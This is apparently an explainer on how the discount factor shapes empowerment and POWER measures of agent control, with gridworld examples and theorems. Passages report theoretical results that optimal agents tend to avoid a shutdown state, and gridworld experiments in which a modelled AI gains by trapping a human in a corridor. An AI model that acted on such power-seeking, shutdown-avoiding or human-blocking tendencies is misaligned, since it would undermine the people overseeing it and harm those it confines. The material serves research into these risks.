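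Suppose someone has to choose a single distribution q as a forecast of where the agent will stop, without knowing its skill. Whatever the forecast, some skill makes it as wrong as possible. The best forecast is the one that keeps this worst case as small as it can be, and the theorem states that the remaining error is the empowerment:

E(s₀) = min over q of max over p of D(p‖q)

Here p ranges over all the distributions the agent can produce. The best q is like the centre of the smallest circle that encloses a set of points. When the agent achieves its full empowerment, every skill it uses lies on that circle's edge. The theorem applies a known result about channel capacity to skills, and it also holds in noisy worlds.

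In the Hall, the best forecast assigns probability 1 − γ to the Hall and γ/3 to each room. A skill that leads to one room results in probability 1 − γ for the Hall and γ for that room. The Hall's probability is the same in both distributions, and the room's differs by a factor of 3, so the divergence is γ log₂ 3, the same score as before.

At γ = 0 the agent always stops where it started, so every region is a single point and every state has zero empowerment. As γ rises, the Hall's region grows sooner, but the Corridor's ends up larger. Both have a radius of 0.84 bits at γ ≈ 0.53. Whether a state is central can therefore depend on the timescale.

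Centrality in this sense can depend on more than physical position. In another of Ji and colleagues' grids, an agent could pick up a key that opened locked areas. At γ = 0.99, the middle of the grid scored highest when the agent held the key. The same cell scored lower without the key, because the agent could reach fewer places from it.

### Empowerment as time saved

Ji and colleagues also show that empowerment measures how much sooner an agent reaches a future state if it commits to a skill. Suppose an agent in the Hall has to stop in one particular room, and starts again from the Hall whenever it stops anywhere else. It needs 3/γ attempts on average if it picks a skill at random each time, but only 1/γ if it always uses the right skill. Commitment makes it three times as fast, a saving of log₂ 3 bits. Commitment saves nothing when the agent stops before leaving the Hall, so the average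 saving is γ log₂ 3 bits.

In general, potential empowerment is the largest average reduction in the logarithm of the expected number of attempts. The unit is attempts, not steps, and γ sets how long each attempt lasts.

In a related version, when the clock stops, the agent picks another skill and continues from where it is instead of going back to the start. A second discount factor, β, controls how many skills into the future the measure covers, while γ still sets how long each skill lasts. The doors scored highly on both eight-by-eight grids in this version too. At a door, the agent's choice of skill strongly affects which side of the wall it can reach soon.

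### Pre-training at different horizons

Schneider and colleagues use the name "discounted empowerment" for a different quantity in *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*. Instead of a random stopping time, they compute n-step empowerment for every n up to the length of an episode and add up the results:

E₁ + λE₂ + λ²E₃ + …

In a deterministic world with no limit on episode length, this sum is proportional to the upper limit described above, with λ in place of γ. The Hall and the Corridor again tie at about 0.53. The sum can still disagree with Ji and colleagues' definition. It gives room A, with its neighbour B, the same score as a state that opens onto two dead ends, because both score 1 bit at every n. Their definition, with γ = 0.5, gives room A 0.32 bits and the other state 0.5 bits.

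Schneider and colleagues used their measure for pre-training, in which an agent practises before it has a task so that it can learn the task faster. Their agents moved around a gridworld in episodes of 32 steps, with empowerment as the only reward. The researchers then trained the agents to reach a goal and repeated this for every possible goal. This took 835 runs for each of the two simpler learning algorithms they tried.

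The comparison of horizons used REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes actions more likely when they led to high returns. Agents pre-trained on empowerment learned faster than agents with no pre-training at every horizon n tested, but the advantage shrank when n was too small or too large. At n = 32, the map of scores was almost flat. The discounted sum worked best. Results depended heavily on n but hardly at all on λ, so λ was set to 0.95 throughout.

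This comparison isolates the measurement horizon better than the Crafter experiment does, because the accumulation discount stayed at 0.99 while the horizon of the measure changed. But the finding about λ may not hold in other worlds. In a grid where an agent can reach most cells from most others, few moves permanently give up distant options, but in a world like the Hall and the Corridor, moving λ from 0.5 to 0.6 would reverse the agent's choice of where to go.

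The benefits also depended on the learning algorithm. They were large for REINFORCE and a basic actor-critic method and smaller for DQN, and there was no clear improvement for PPO. When the researchers made the agent's moves unreliable, they pre-trained with 5-step empowerment instead of the discounted sum, so that test doesn't show how the sum performs under those conditions.

### Helping someone else keep control

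Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, trained an AI assistant to increase a person's effective empowerment without trying to work out what the person wanted. The assistant's reward was the information that the person's current action carried about the state after a geometrically distributed number of steps. All the experiments used simulated people.

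They compared their method with the one in *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020), which simulates random actions for a chosen length of time and measures how much the final states vary. Their description of earlier methods of this kind as looking only one step ahead doesn't quite fit *AvE*.

In the first test, a simulated person walked to a goal on a grid while the assistant moved blocks out of the way. With two blocks, both methods eventually earned similar rewards, although the newer one learned more slowly. With five, seven and ten blocks, the newer method earned much more, and the older one did worse than an assistant that acted at random. The second test used Overcooked, a game in which two players prepare dishes together. The table gives the average reward in three kitchens, including for an assistant that tried to infer the person's goals.

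| Kitchen | Newer method | Inferring goals | Older method | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

These results favour the newer method, but they don't show that its longer horizon is the reason. The older method simulates random actions, while the newer one learns from the person's actual actions. The newer method also estimates information with neural networks instead of using the spread of final states. Either difference could account for much of the gap.

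Myers and colleagues tested one change of timescale directly by comparing their usual assistant with a greedy one. The usual assistant added up empowerment over time with a discount factor of 0.9. The greedy assistant used a discount factor of 0, so it considered only the immediate reward from each action, and it did far worse. This shows that the assistant benefits from planning for the person's later control. It doesn't show whether measuring control further ahead would also help, because the measurement horizon was the same for both assistants.

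## How POWER changes with the discount factor

A discount factor γ sets POWER's timescale, as it does for discounted empowerment. The reward prior stays fixed as γ varies, so any change in a state's POWER comes only from the timescale.

### From the value of one goal to POWER

Suppose an agent in state s knows its reward function R. The optimal value of s, written V*_R(s, γ), is the highest expected return that any policy can earn from there. In the Hall, the best policy enters whichever of the three rooms has the highest reward. The agent collects the Hall's own reward at step 0 and the room's reward at every step after that. The later weights γ + γ² + γ³ + … add up to γ/(1−γ), so the optimal value is

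V*_R(Hall, γ) = R(Hall) + γ/(1−γ) × (highest reward among the three rooms)

Averaging the optimal value over reward functions requires a prior. A simple one draws each state's reward independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. A single draw averages 1/2, and the largest of k draws averages k/(k+1), which is 3/4 for three rooms. The Hall's average optimal value is therefore 1/2 + 3/4 × γ/(1−γ), or 1.25 at γ = 0.5, 7.25 at γ = 0.9 and 74.75 at γ = 0.99.

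These numbers need two corrections before they can measure control. The 1/2 is the average reward of the Hall itself, which the agent receives whatever it does, so Turner and colleagues subtract it. What remains grows without limit as γ approaches 1, although the agent still has the same three rooms to choose from. It also shrinks to nothing as γ approaches 0, because the first reward that the agent can influence is one step away and carries a factor of γ. Multiplying by (1−γ)/γ removes both effects:

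POWER(s, γ) = (1−γ)/γ × average over R of [V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)]

The Hall's POWER is then 3/4 at every γ. The formula can also be read as a weighted average of the rewards the agent would collect from step 1 onward if it acted optimally. The weights are 1−γ, (1−γ)γ, (1−γ)γ² and so on, and they add up to 1.

If every state has the same average reward, the corrections don't affect which of two states ranks higher at a given γ, because they subtract the same number from both scores and multiply both by the same factor. They matter when comparing scores at different values of γ, or when the prior gives some states a higher average reward than others. For example, if the Hall always had a reward of 1, the uncorrected average would include a reward that didn't depend on the agent's choices.

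Turner and colleagues also give a practical reason to care about the average optimal value. If an agent receives a new task from time to time, drawn from a known distribution, and has enough free time between tasks to get anywhere in its environment, it should wait in the state with the highest average optimal value.

With uniform rewards, the lowest possible POWER score is 1/2, the average reward. An agent gets this score when it has no influence over its future, as in every dead-end room. In an environment with fifteen states, the highest possible score is 15/16, which an agent can reach only if it can move to any state in one step and stay there.

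### The Hall and the Corridor

An agent in the Corridor must spend step 1 in the Lobby, where the reward averages 1/2 and has weight 1−γ. From step 2 on, it receives the reward of the best of eight rooms, which averages 8/9 and has the remaining weight, γ. The Corridor's POWER is therefore (1−γ)/2 + 8γ/9. This equals the Hall's POWER of 3/4 when γ = 9/14 (about 0.64), an effective horizon of 2.8 steps.

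The same reasoning works for a corridor of any length. Turner's (2022) doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, proves that each forced step multiplies the weight of the eventual choice by γ and gives the remaining weight to the average reward. If the agent needs ten steps to reach the Lobby, the score is (1−γ¹⁰)/2 + 8γ¹⁰/9, and the reversal comes at a γ of about 0.96.

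| γ | Hall | Corridor | Ten-step corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 0.750 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.750 | 0.694 | 0.500 |
| 0.6 | 0.750 | 0.733 | 0.502 |
| 0.7 | 0.750 | 0.772 | 0.511 |
| 0.9 | 0.750 | 0.850 | 0.636 |
| 0.99 | 0.750 | 0.885 | 0.852 |
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.889 | 0.889 |

Turner and colleagues work through a smaller case of the same kind in an early version of their paper. From one state, the agent can move directly to either of two dead ends, while from another it must wait one step before choosing among three. The second state has the higher average optimal value only when γ is above 2/3.

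No matter how many rooms lie beyond the Lobby, the Corridor's score would be at most 1/2 + γ/2, because no reward can exceed 1. The Hall would therefore still rank higher at every γ below 0.5.

The reversal point also depends on the reward prior. Suppose each state is worth 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. Good rooms are then rare, and a choice of eight is much better than a choice of three, so the Corridor overtakes the Hall at γ ≈ 0.36. If the probability is 0.9 instead, three rooms almost always include a good one, and the Corridor overtakes the Hall only at γ ≈ 0.99. The effective horizon at the reversal is less than 2 steps for the first prior and 100 for the second. Which state has more POWER therefore depends on how hard the agent's goals are to satisfy as well as how patient the agent is.

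### The two ends of the scale

The formula divides by zero at γ = 0, so the score there is the limit as γ approaches 0. In this limit, only the reward at step 1 counts. If actions are deterministic and rewards are independent draws from the same distribution, POWER depends only on the number of possible next states. The Hall has three, so it scores 3/4, and the Corridor has one, so it scores 1/2.

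At γ = 1, again taken as a limit, finite delays don't matter. The score is the highest long-run average reward the agent can get, averaged over the prior. In a deterministic environment, the agent gets this by settling into a cycle of states that it repeats forever. A dead end is a cycle with one state. In a noisy environment, the long-run share of time the agent spends in each state takes the place of the cycle. Turner and colleagues call this a recurrent state distribution.

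Long cycles add less POWER than dead ends because averaging rewards over each cycle's states makes the cycles' values more alike. With uniformly distributed rewards and γ = 1, POWER is 0.67 for a choice between two dead ends and 0.62 for a choice between two separate two-state cycles.

In the hub with three side rooms, where the agent has to move at every step, n-step empowerment alternates forever as n grows, but POWER converges as γ approaches 1. The best policy visits the side room with the highest reward every other step, so the hub's POWER is (3/4 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which falls smoothly from 0.75 at γ = 0 to 0.625 at γ = 1. A state that opens onto two dead ends has a POWER of 2/3 at every γ, which is lower than the hub's when γ is below 0.5 and higher when γ is above 0.5.

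A figure in the thesis shows a state where which of two actions seeks more POWER depends on γ. The agent can go up, go down or stay where it is. Going down leads to the state with more possible next states, so it seeks more POWER than going up when γ is near 0. The order reverses when γ is near 1, because going up leads to the state with better long-run options. At γ = 1 itself, no action seeks more POWER than staying put. Turner suggests that short-sighted optimal agents might tend to gather short-term POWER and far-sighted ones long-term POWER.

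### Between the two ends

Turner and colleagues prove that POWER is Lipschitz continuous in γ, which limits how fast it can change as γ varies. One state's POWER can therefore overtake another's only by passing through a value of γ where the two are equal. N-step empowerment can instead jump as n increases by one, as it does in the ten-step corridor, where it goes from 0 bits to 3.

Because POWER is continuous in γ, a state that scores strictly higher than another at γ = 1 also scores higher at every γ close enough to 1. How close γ must be depends on the environment. The ten-step corridor overtakes the Hall at an effective horizon of about 23 steps, and a hundred-step corridor does so at about 227. A result at γ = 1 is therefore informative about a real agent only if the agent's effective horizon is long compared with the delays in its environment.

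The score can also rise and then fall as γ increases. In one of the thesis's examples, the agent can choose among two states at step 1 and three at step 2, but has only one available from step 3 onward. With uniform rewards, the score is 0.667 at γ = 0, rises slightly to 0.674 at γ ≈ 0.17, and then falls toward 0.5 as γ approaches 1. It rises at first because the wider choice at step 2 begins to count, then falls because the steps with no choice get more weight.

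As a result, the ranking of two states can reverse more than once. Suppose state A leads to two states, either of which leads to the same eight rooms, and all eight rooms lead to one dead-end cellar. State B leads to three states, all of which lead to a single lobby that opens onto two dead ends. With uniform rewards, their scores are

POWER(A, γ) = 2/3 + 2γ/9 − 7γ²/18

POWER(B, γ) = 3/4 − γ/4 + γ²/6

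B scores higher than A when γ is below 0.25 or above 0.6, and A scores higher in between. B has more options in the short and long term, while A has more in the medium term. Comparing them only at low and high values of γ would miss the range where A scores higher.

Turner states that in any finite environment these reversals eventually stop, so the ranking of all states stays the same once γ is close enough to 1. The proof relies on Lipschitz continuity, which isn't enough because two Lipschitz curves can still cross infinitely often. The thesis conjectures that two states with different POWER curves tie at only finitely many values of γ, which would close this gap. The conclusion does hold for uniform rewards, because each state's POWER then consists of finitely many pieces, each a ratio of polynomials in γ, and two such curves can change order only finitely many times.

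### States that can reach each other

If two states can each reach the other in one step with certainty, their POWER can't differ by much when γ is near 1. From state s, the agent can always step to the other state s′ and then do what it would have done from there. This gives it the reward of s′ once, with a weight of 1−γ, and then the whole POWER of s′, with a weight of γ:

POWER(s, γ) ≥ (1−γ) × (average reward of s′) + γ × POWER(s′, γ)

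The same inequality holds with s and s′ swapped, so if rewards lie between b and c, the two scores differ by at most (c−b)(1−γ). For rewards between 0 and 1, the difference is at most 0.1 at γ = 0.9 and at most 0.01 at γ = 0.99.

The bound applies only to neighbouring states, but adding it up along a path limits the difference between distant ones. Opposite corners of an open ten-by-ten grid are 18 steps apart, so at γ = 0.99 their POWER differs by at most 0.18. Turner shows that at γ = 1, all states have the same POWER if every state can reach every other, as in this grid.

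N-step empowerment likewise differs little between states when n is large. Where the agent waits between tasks hardly matters if its tasks are long and its γ is near 1.

The bound doesn't apply to the Hall and the Corridor because neither can reach the other. Their scores still differ by 0.14 at γ = 1.

### When the best action depends on γ

POWER averages over agents that each act optimally for their own reward function, so it helps to know when γ changes what such an agent does. An early version of the POWER paper answers this for deterministic environments, and the thesis repeats the theorem. Some reward function makes the best action at a state depend on γ exactly when the following conditions hold:

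- The agent has two possible next states, A and B, and B leads in one step to a state C that A does not lead to.
- Either the agent cannot go directly to C, or A leads in one step neither back to itself nor to B.

Informally, it must be possible to make the agent choose between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. Turner expects the vast majority of deterministic environments to meet these conditions. The main exceptions are environments whose states are very directly connected. For example, if every state leads directly to every state, including itself, the agent should go straight to the state with the highest reward and stay there, whatever its γ.

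Start meets the conditions, with the Hall as A, the Corridor as B and the Lobby as C. Suppose the Hall has a reward of 0.1, one room beyond the Lobby has a reward of 1, and everything else has a reward of 0. The agent should then enter the Hall when γ is below about 0.27 and the Corridor when γ is higher.

Once the agent is in the Hall or the Corridor, it picks the best room available, whatever the value of γ. The order of the two places by POWER still reverses as γ changes, because γ determines how much weight their rooms get.

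For any one reward function in a finite environment, the best policy stops changing once γ is close enough to 1. Researchers call such a policy Blackwell optimal, and in the POWER theorems, optimal behaviour at γ = 1 means following one. Usually, no single value of γ is close enough to 1 for every reward function. If the best room off the Hall is worth 0.99, the best room beyond the Lobby is worth 1 and everything else is worth 0, the agent should choose the Corridor only when γ is above 0.99. If the two rooms' values were closer together, γ would have to be even closer to 1.

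As γ increases from 0 to 1, an agent's preferred policy can change several times before settling. Turner proves that, in an environment with N states, the ranking of any two policies can reverse at most 2N − 1 times over this range. For the fifteen states of the Hall and the Corridor, the limit is 29, though the actual number may be much lower.

For some goals, changing γ never changes the optimal policy. In a deterministic environment, for example, an agent that gets a reward in only one state should always take the quickest route there. Lowering γ reduces the value of a delayed reward, but the agent has no other reward to pursue instead.

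Changing the reward function can also offset a change in γ. For any reward function and discount factor, Turner and colleagues show how to construct another reward function that has the same optimal policies at a different discount factor. For example, an extremely short-sighted agent can act like a patient one if the reward for each state is the patient agent's optimal value there. The effects of γ on POWER described above depend on keeping the reward prior fixed, and could be different if the prior changed too.

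### Which results hold at every discount factor

Turner and colleagues compare two states without choosing γ by checking whether the second state's set of options contains a copy of the first's. It contains a copy if relabelling some of the states turns every useful future available from the first state into one available from the second, with the same timing. The second state then has at least as much POWER as the first at every γ, for most reward priors.

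For example, a second hall with four rooms would contain a copy of the Hall. With uniform rewards, the second hall would score 4/5 and the Hall 3/4 at every γ. Neither the Hall nor the Corridor contains a copy of the other, because the Hall has too few rooms and the agent can't enter any of the Corridor's eight rooms at step 1. The theorem therefore doesn't rank the two, which is necessary if their ranking depends on γ.

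At γ = 1, timing doesn't matter, so the comparison requires only that one option's long-run cycles contain a copy of the other's. The eight rooms beyond the Lobby contain a copy of the Hall's three, so the theorem for γ = 1 ranks the Corridor higher.

| Result | Holds at |
|---|---|
| A state whose options contain a copy of another's has at least as much POWER | every γ |
| Under further conditions, an action that keeps such options open tends to be optimal | every γ |
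| A state that offers a copy of another's long-run cycles, and possibly more, has at least as much POWER | γ = 1 |
| Optimal policies tend to end up in the larger of two comparable sets of long-run cycles | γ = 1 |
| Optimal policies tend to avoid any particular dead end when others are available | γ = 1 |

The results for γ = 1 apply to many more environments because they depend only on where the agent ends up. They are also the ones that researchers use to argue about shutdown. Turner and colleagues take a small grid, from a standard AI textbook, with eleven places where an agent could settle, and treat one of them as being switched off. If rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each place is equally likely to be the best. The optimal policy at γ = 1 therefore avoids shutdown for 10 out of 11 reward functions. By the same argument, an agent at Start should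 choose the Corridor for 8 out of 11 reward functions, since eight of the eleven rooms lie that way.

The argument doesn't apply unchanged to an impatient agent. When γ is near 0, an agent's choice at Start depends almost entirely on whether the Hall or the Corridor itself has the higher reward, so the agent prefers each for about half of all reward functions.

### What "most" means

The final version of the paper defines "most" reward functions by comparing reordered versions of each one, which assign the same rewards to the states in a different order. One action is better than another for "most" reward functions if, for every reward function, it is better under at least as many reordered versions as the other action is. Claims about POWER use reordered versions of a reward prior in the same way.

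In the fifteen-state environment, there are fifteen goals that reward a single state. At every γ above 0, an agent at Start should enter the Corridor for ten of them, where the reward is in the Corridor, the Lobby or one of the eight rooms. It should go to the Hall for four, where the reward is in the Hall or one of its three rooms. When the reward is at Start, the choice makes no difference.

This way of counting doesn't assume a particular distribution over goals. Its weakness is that it counts all the reordered versions equally, including goals that nobody would give an agent. "Most" therefore doesn't mean "most of the goals that training is likely to produce". A claim about those goals would require evidence about which goals training tends to produce.

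### When seeking POWER is a detour

An action that leads to more POWER is not always optimal for more goals, and Turner and colleagues give a counterexample at γ = 1. An agent can move to B or to C. From B it can settle in any of three places, and from C in only two of them. With uniform rewards, B has POWER of 3/4 and C has 2/3, so moving to B seeks more POWER.

Yet moving to B is optimal for only a third of goals. The agent can reach two of the three places from B only by going through C, so if either of those is the best one, it should go straight to C. Moving to B first is better only when the remaining place is the best one.

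The theorem for every γ avoids this problem by adding further conditions. In an early version of the paper, one condition is that neither action leads to states the agent could also reach by taking the other. B breaks this condition because it leads to C. Real environments often break it too, since different first moves commonly lead to many of the same states later.

When the discount factor is low, the action that is optimal for more reward functions can lead to a state with less POWER, even when the two actions lead to entirely different places. Suppose the reward prior puts a reward of 1 in one of the fifteen states at random. The Hall then has POWER 3/15 at every γ and the Corridor has (1 + 7γ)/15, so the Hall has more POWER when γ is below 2/7. At γ = 0.2, the Hall has 0.20 and the Corridor has 0.16, but going from Start to the Corridor is still optimal for ten of the possible reward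 locations, and going to the Hall for only four.

POWER measures how much discounted reward an agent can get, while the vote counts only which action is better. An impatient agent whose target lies beyond the Lobby gets little discounted reward from reaching it, so that goal adds little to the Corridor's POWER. The agent should still enter the Corridor, because it can get no reward by entering the Hall. An agent can therefore have good reason to enter the Corridor even at timescales where the Hall has more POWER.

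### Agents that cannot find the best policy

All these results assume that the agent knows its environment and acts optimally for every reward function. Turner and colleagues point out that this assumption can give odd results. Someone buying a lottery ticket could, in principle, choose the winning numbers, but we wouldn't normally say they have the power to win.

In their more formal example, an agent can go left or right. On the left it can easily reach either of two dead ends. The right has three dead ends, but two of them can each be reached only by one particular action out of an astronomically large number. The right has more POWER at every γ because it has more dead ends. But an agent that learns by trying actions would almost certainly never find the two that are hard to reach, so in practice it has more control on the left.

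They therefore define a second version of POWER that uses only the policies the agent knows how to find. At γ = 1 with uniform rewards, the agent's score at the start is 1/2 if it acts at random. It rises to 3/4 once the agent can reach the three easy dead ends, and to 5/6 if it learns to reach all five. This score can therefore rise when the agent learns something, even if its position stays the same.

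This version lacks some of ordinary POWER's mathematical guarantees. A small change in γ might make the agent switch to a completely different policy, so the score can jump, and it may not approach a limit as γ approaches 1. Ordinary POWER varies smoothly with γ partly because it assumes that the agent always acts optimally.

### Estimating POWER

Most environments have no simple formula for POWER, but a program can estimate it by drawing many reward functions from the prior, finding the best policy for each and averaging the results. Turner gives a bound on the sampling error that depends on neither γ nor the number of states. For rewards between 0 and 1, about 18,400 reward functions are enough to keep the error for one state below 0.01 with 95% probability.

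An error of 0.01 may be too large when γ is near 1. At γ = 0.99, neighbouring states that can reach each other differ in POWER by at most 0.01, so an error of that size could hide or reverse their ranking. Reducing the error to 0.001 would take about 1.8 million reward functions if the program sampled them separately for each state. It would need far fewer if it used the same reward functions for every state, because neighbouring states would then have almost the same error, which largely cancels when we compare them.

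## Gridworld experiments on POWER at short and long horizons

Turner and colleagues' theorems limit how POWER can vary with γ, but they don't show what a map of POWER scores looks like in a particular world. In October 2022, Edouard Harris and Simon Suo published what they believed were the first experiments on POWER in a three-part series, *Instrumental convergence*, from Gladstone AI, a company Harris co-founded. The first part maps a single agent's POWER at short and long horizons. The other two add a second agent and examine whether positions that are good for one are bad for the other.

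### One agent in a maze

The main test world was a maze of 31 open cells in a seven-by-seven square. At each step the agent could move to a neighbouring open cell or stay in place. The researchers estimated the POWER of every cell by sampling reward functions, drawing each cell's reward independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. They repeated this for discount factors from 0.01 to 0.99.

At γ = 0.01, Harris found the highest scores at junctions, the lowest at dead ends, and intermediate scores in corridors. Junctions scored about the same wherever they were. This agrees with the theory, because only the next reward matters when γ is near 0. Counting the option to stay, an agent has two choices at a dead end, three in a corridor and four at a three-way junction. The average best reward is therefore about 0.67, 0.75 and 0.80, a range of 0.13.

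At γ = 0.99, the highest scores were near the middle of the maze. Harris compares two junctions with the same number of exits. From one, the agent needs at least ten steps to reach the far corner, while from the other it can reach any cell in seven steps or fewer. The two score about the same at γ = 0.01, but the second scores higher at long horizons. In a larger grid with 220 cells, the highest scores also shifted from local junctions to central positions as the horizon lengthened.

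### What "concentrated" means

Harris describes this shift as POWER becoming concentrated in fewer states as the horizon grows, and suggests that several far-sighted agents might compete for those states. This is compatible with the theorem that states which can reach each other have nearly equal POWER when γ is near 1, because Harris is describing relative scores. Each map's colour scale runs from the lowest score on that map to the highest, so a central cell can be bright yellow and a dead end dark blue even when their scores are almost the same.

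The reasoning behind that theorem also limits the differences in POWER across the maze. If a cell is one step from a better cell, its POWER is lower by at most 1−γ times the gap between the better cell's POWER and the average reward of 1/2. No cell's POWER can exceed 31/32, the average of the highest of 31 rewards, so at γ = 0.99 each step lowers POWER by less than 0.005. The central junction is at most seven steps from any cell, so its POWER exceeds that of any other cell by at most about 0.03. At γ = 0.9999 the difference would be at most about 0.0003, but the map could look just as concentrated.

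The central cells still rank highest because they have a short average distance to the other cells. A very patient agent usually heads for the best cell in the maze wherever it starts, so its starting point matters mainly because of the lower rewards it collects on the way. Klyubin and colleagues found a similar link between central position and 10-step empowerment in their maze.

Whether the central position is worth competing for depends on how we measure its advantage. A lead of 0.03 in POWER at γ = 0.99 is worth about 3 units of total discounted reward, roughly what the agent could earn in three steps in an excellent cell. That is far more than a junction's advantage in total reward at γ = 0.01, but small compared with a total of more than 90. Being far from the centre delays a patient agent but doesn't stop it from reaching any cell.

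Harris adds that POWER itself, as opposed to its relative distribution, always increases with the horizon, because a far-sighted agent has more options to consider. This is true in these mazes, but only because the agent can stay in any cell and so never has to leave a good reward for a worse one. In the hub with three side rooms, where the agent has to keep moving, POWER falls as γ rises.

### Defining POWER for two agents

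Turner and colleagues conjectured that when γ is near 1, optimal policies tend to gain resources at the expense of other agents, a conjecture that Thorstad repeats. Testing it requires a definition of POWER for more than one agent. The original definition uses the best return an agent can get, but with two agents, each one's best policy depends on the other's. More than one pair of policies can be mutual best responses, and different pairs can give different returns.

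Stavrianos and Turner (2021), in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, had already extended the idea to a limited class of games. Harris and Suo instead made the agents learn one after the other. One agent represents a human and the other a powerful AI:

1. Draw a reward function for the human and another for the AI.
2. Find the human's best policy while the AI moves at random.
3. Freeze the human's policy and find the AI's best policy against it.
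4. Calculate the return that each agent gets from every state when both follow these policies.

The reason for this order is that a powerful AI would probably learn so much faster than a human that, from its point of view, the human would seem to stand still. The two scores are

POWER_H(s, γ) = (1−γ)/γ × average of [V_H(s, γ) − R_H(s)]

POWER_A(s, γ) = (1−γ)/γ × average of [V_A(s, γ) − R_A(s)]

where H is the human, A is the AI, and the averages are over many pairs of reward functions. V_A is the best return the AI can get against the human's frozen policy. V_H is the return that the frozen policy earns after the AI has adapted to it, and this may be well below the best the human could do. The human's score therefore measures how well old habits work in a world that the AI has changed, while the AI's score is closer to the original POWER.

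A state now specifies both agents' positions, so the 31-cell maze has 31 × 31 = 961 states. To measure conflict, Harris and Suo calculated the correlation between the two agents' POWER across all states. A negative correlation means that states with high POWER for one agent tend to have low POWER for the other.

The first experiment used a three-by-three grid. When the agents always had the same reward function, the correlation between their POWER was 1. When their reward functions were independent, it was about −0.5, a result called "instrumental misalignment-by-default". With the mixture of shared and independent goals tested, the POWER correlation rose to zero only when the correlation between the agents' rewards reached about 0.2.

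### How the conflict changes with γ

In the maze, Harris and Suo compared γ = 0.1 with γ = 0.99, keeping the reward functions independent. They ran each case once with and once without a rule that the agents could not occupy the same cell. The table gives the correlation between the two agents' POWER.

| | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents may share a cell | −0.54 | −0.32 |
| Agents may not share a cell | −0.45 | −0.45 |

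Forbidding agents from sharing a cell weakened the conflict between short-sighted agents and strengthened it between far-sighted ones. When agents could share a cell, the negative correlation was weaker at the longer horizon, and when they could not, it was the same at both horizons. The results in the table therefore give little support to the conjecture that patience makes agents' interests clash more.

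A negative correlation shows how consistently two scores move in opposite directions, but not by how much. Two agents' POWER scores could be strongly negatively correlated even if neither agent had much POWER to lose.

### Why short-sighted agents conflict

The agents conflict even though their goals are unrelated and they can walk through each other. At γ = 0.1, this is in large part because the human can't predict the AI.

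When γ is near 0, the AI knows the human's next move, so it knows the reward each of its own moves will bring. With four moves, it scores about 4/5 wherever the human is. The human learned its policy while the AI moved at random, so the human can only compare its own moves by their average reward over the AI's possible moves. These averages get closer to 1/2 as the AI's number of moves increases, so the human gains less by choosing between them. A human with four moves would score about 0.67 if the AI had three moves and 0.65 if the AI had four.

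Harris and Suo's results at γ = 0.1 fit this account. For a human in the same cell, POWER was 0.680 when the AI was in a corridor and 0.653 when the AI was at a junction. Junctions raise the AI's POWER and lower the human's, which makes the correlation negative. But when only the next reward counts, the AI's choice is unrelated to the human's rewards, so an AI that pursues its own goal leaves the human no worse off than one that moves at random.

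The negative correlation also depends on what the agents are rewarded for. Harris and Suo drew a separate reward for every pair of positions, so each agent's reward depends on where the other one is. If each agent's reward depended only on its own cell, and the agents could still pass through each other, neither one's POWER would depend on the other's position. The correlation across the 961 states would then be exactly zero for any γ, so independent goals don't lead to conflict by themselves.

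Forbidding overlap makes short-sighted agents' POWER scores less opposed, because adjacent agents block some of each other's moves and so both tend to have less POWER. In the corridor example, the rule cut the human's POWER from 0.680 to 0.640 when the AI was right next to the human. When the AI was at the junction, the human's POWER hardly changed, at 0.651, so the ranking of the two states reversed.

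### Blocking a corridor

At γ = 0.99, the same rule lets the AI trap the human. The maze has a dead-end corridor in its upper right corner, and an AI standing at the exit can keep the human inside. The AI's POWER was highest when the human was in the corridor and the AI was close enough to block the exit. The human's POWER was much lower in those states.

In reply to a reader, Harris explained that to block the exit, the AI has to stay at the entrance, which limits its own movements. In this maze the AI did better by keeping its own options open, but being able to trap the human still added to its score, even if it didn't do so.

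The theorem about states that can reach each other doesn't rule out large differences here, because it applies when an agent can move between two states whenever it likes. A trapped human can't return to the rest of the maze until the AI moves, so the human's loss can last, as it does for an agent that has entered the Hall and can no longer reach the Corridor's eight rooms. A patient agent loses little from being delayed but can lose a great deal if another agent permanently removes its options. This suggests a better reason to expect conflict at long horizons than the concentration of POWER in central cells.

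Harris and Suo noticed that the benefit of blocking appeared "fairly abruptly" somewhere above γ = 0.9, but did not publish the data. They suggest that the AI has to be far-sighted enough to "realize" the advantage. However, the AI in their experiments finds its best policy at every γ, so raising γ gives later rewards more weight but doesn't change how far ahead the AI can see. The change may also be more gradual than it looks. The effective horizon grows from 10 steps to 100 between γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99, and a map whose colours show only relative scores could exaggerate the jump.

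### How far the results extend

Harris and Suo present their findings as examples of effects that can occur, and say that they are far from a systematic study. The mazes are tiny, and the AI always has a perfect model of the human. How the AI moves while the human is learning also mattered. In early tests, the human was more vulnerable to the AI after learning alongside an AI with a fixed, predictable policy than after learning alongside one with a random policy.

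Both agents in the experiments had the same discount factor, so the results can't show whose horizon matters. Raising γ changed the policy the human learned, the AI's response to it and the weights in both scores. Pairing a patient AI with a short-sighted human opponent, and then a short-sighted AI with a patient one, would help separate these effects.

All the maps also use uniform rewards. Harris and Suo point out that real rewards are often rare and very unequal, and suggest testing other distributions. The reward prior strongly affects where the Hall and the Corridor swap ranks, so it could also shift the value of γ at which blocking becomes attractive.

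Harris released the code for these experiments later in October 2022 as POWERplay, but nobody appears to have published a replication that varies γ. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) takes up the related problem of how an AI could protect human power. It proposes a measure that covers many possible human goals, allows for people's limited rationality and gives extra weight to those with little power. It then works out how an AI that aims to increase this measure would behave in several simple situations.

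## Whether the two measures agree on the same timescale

The two measures can disagree about which of two states has more control, even at the same γ. At γ = 0.6, discounted empowerment is higher in the Corridor (1.08 bits against 0.95), while POWER with uniform rewards is higher in the Hall (0.75 against 0.73). The measures rank the Corridor and the Hall the same way when γ is below about 0.53 or above about 0.64.

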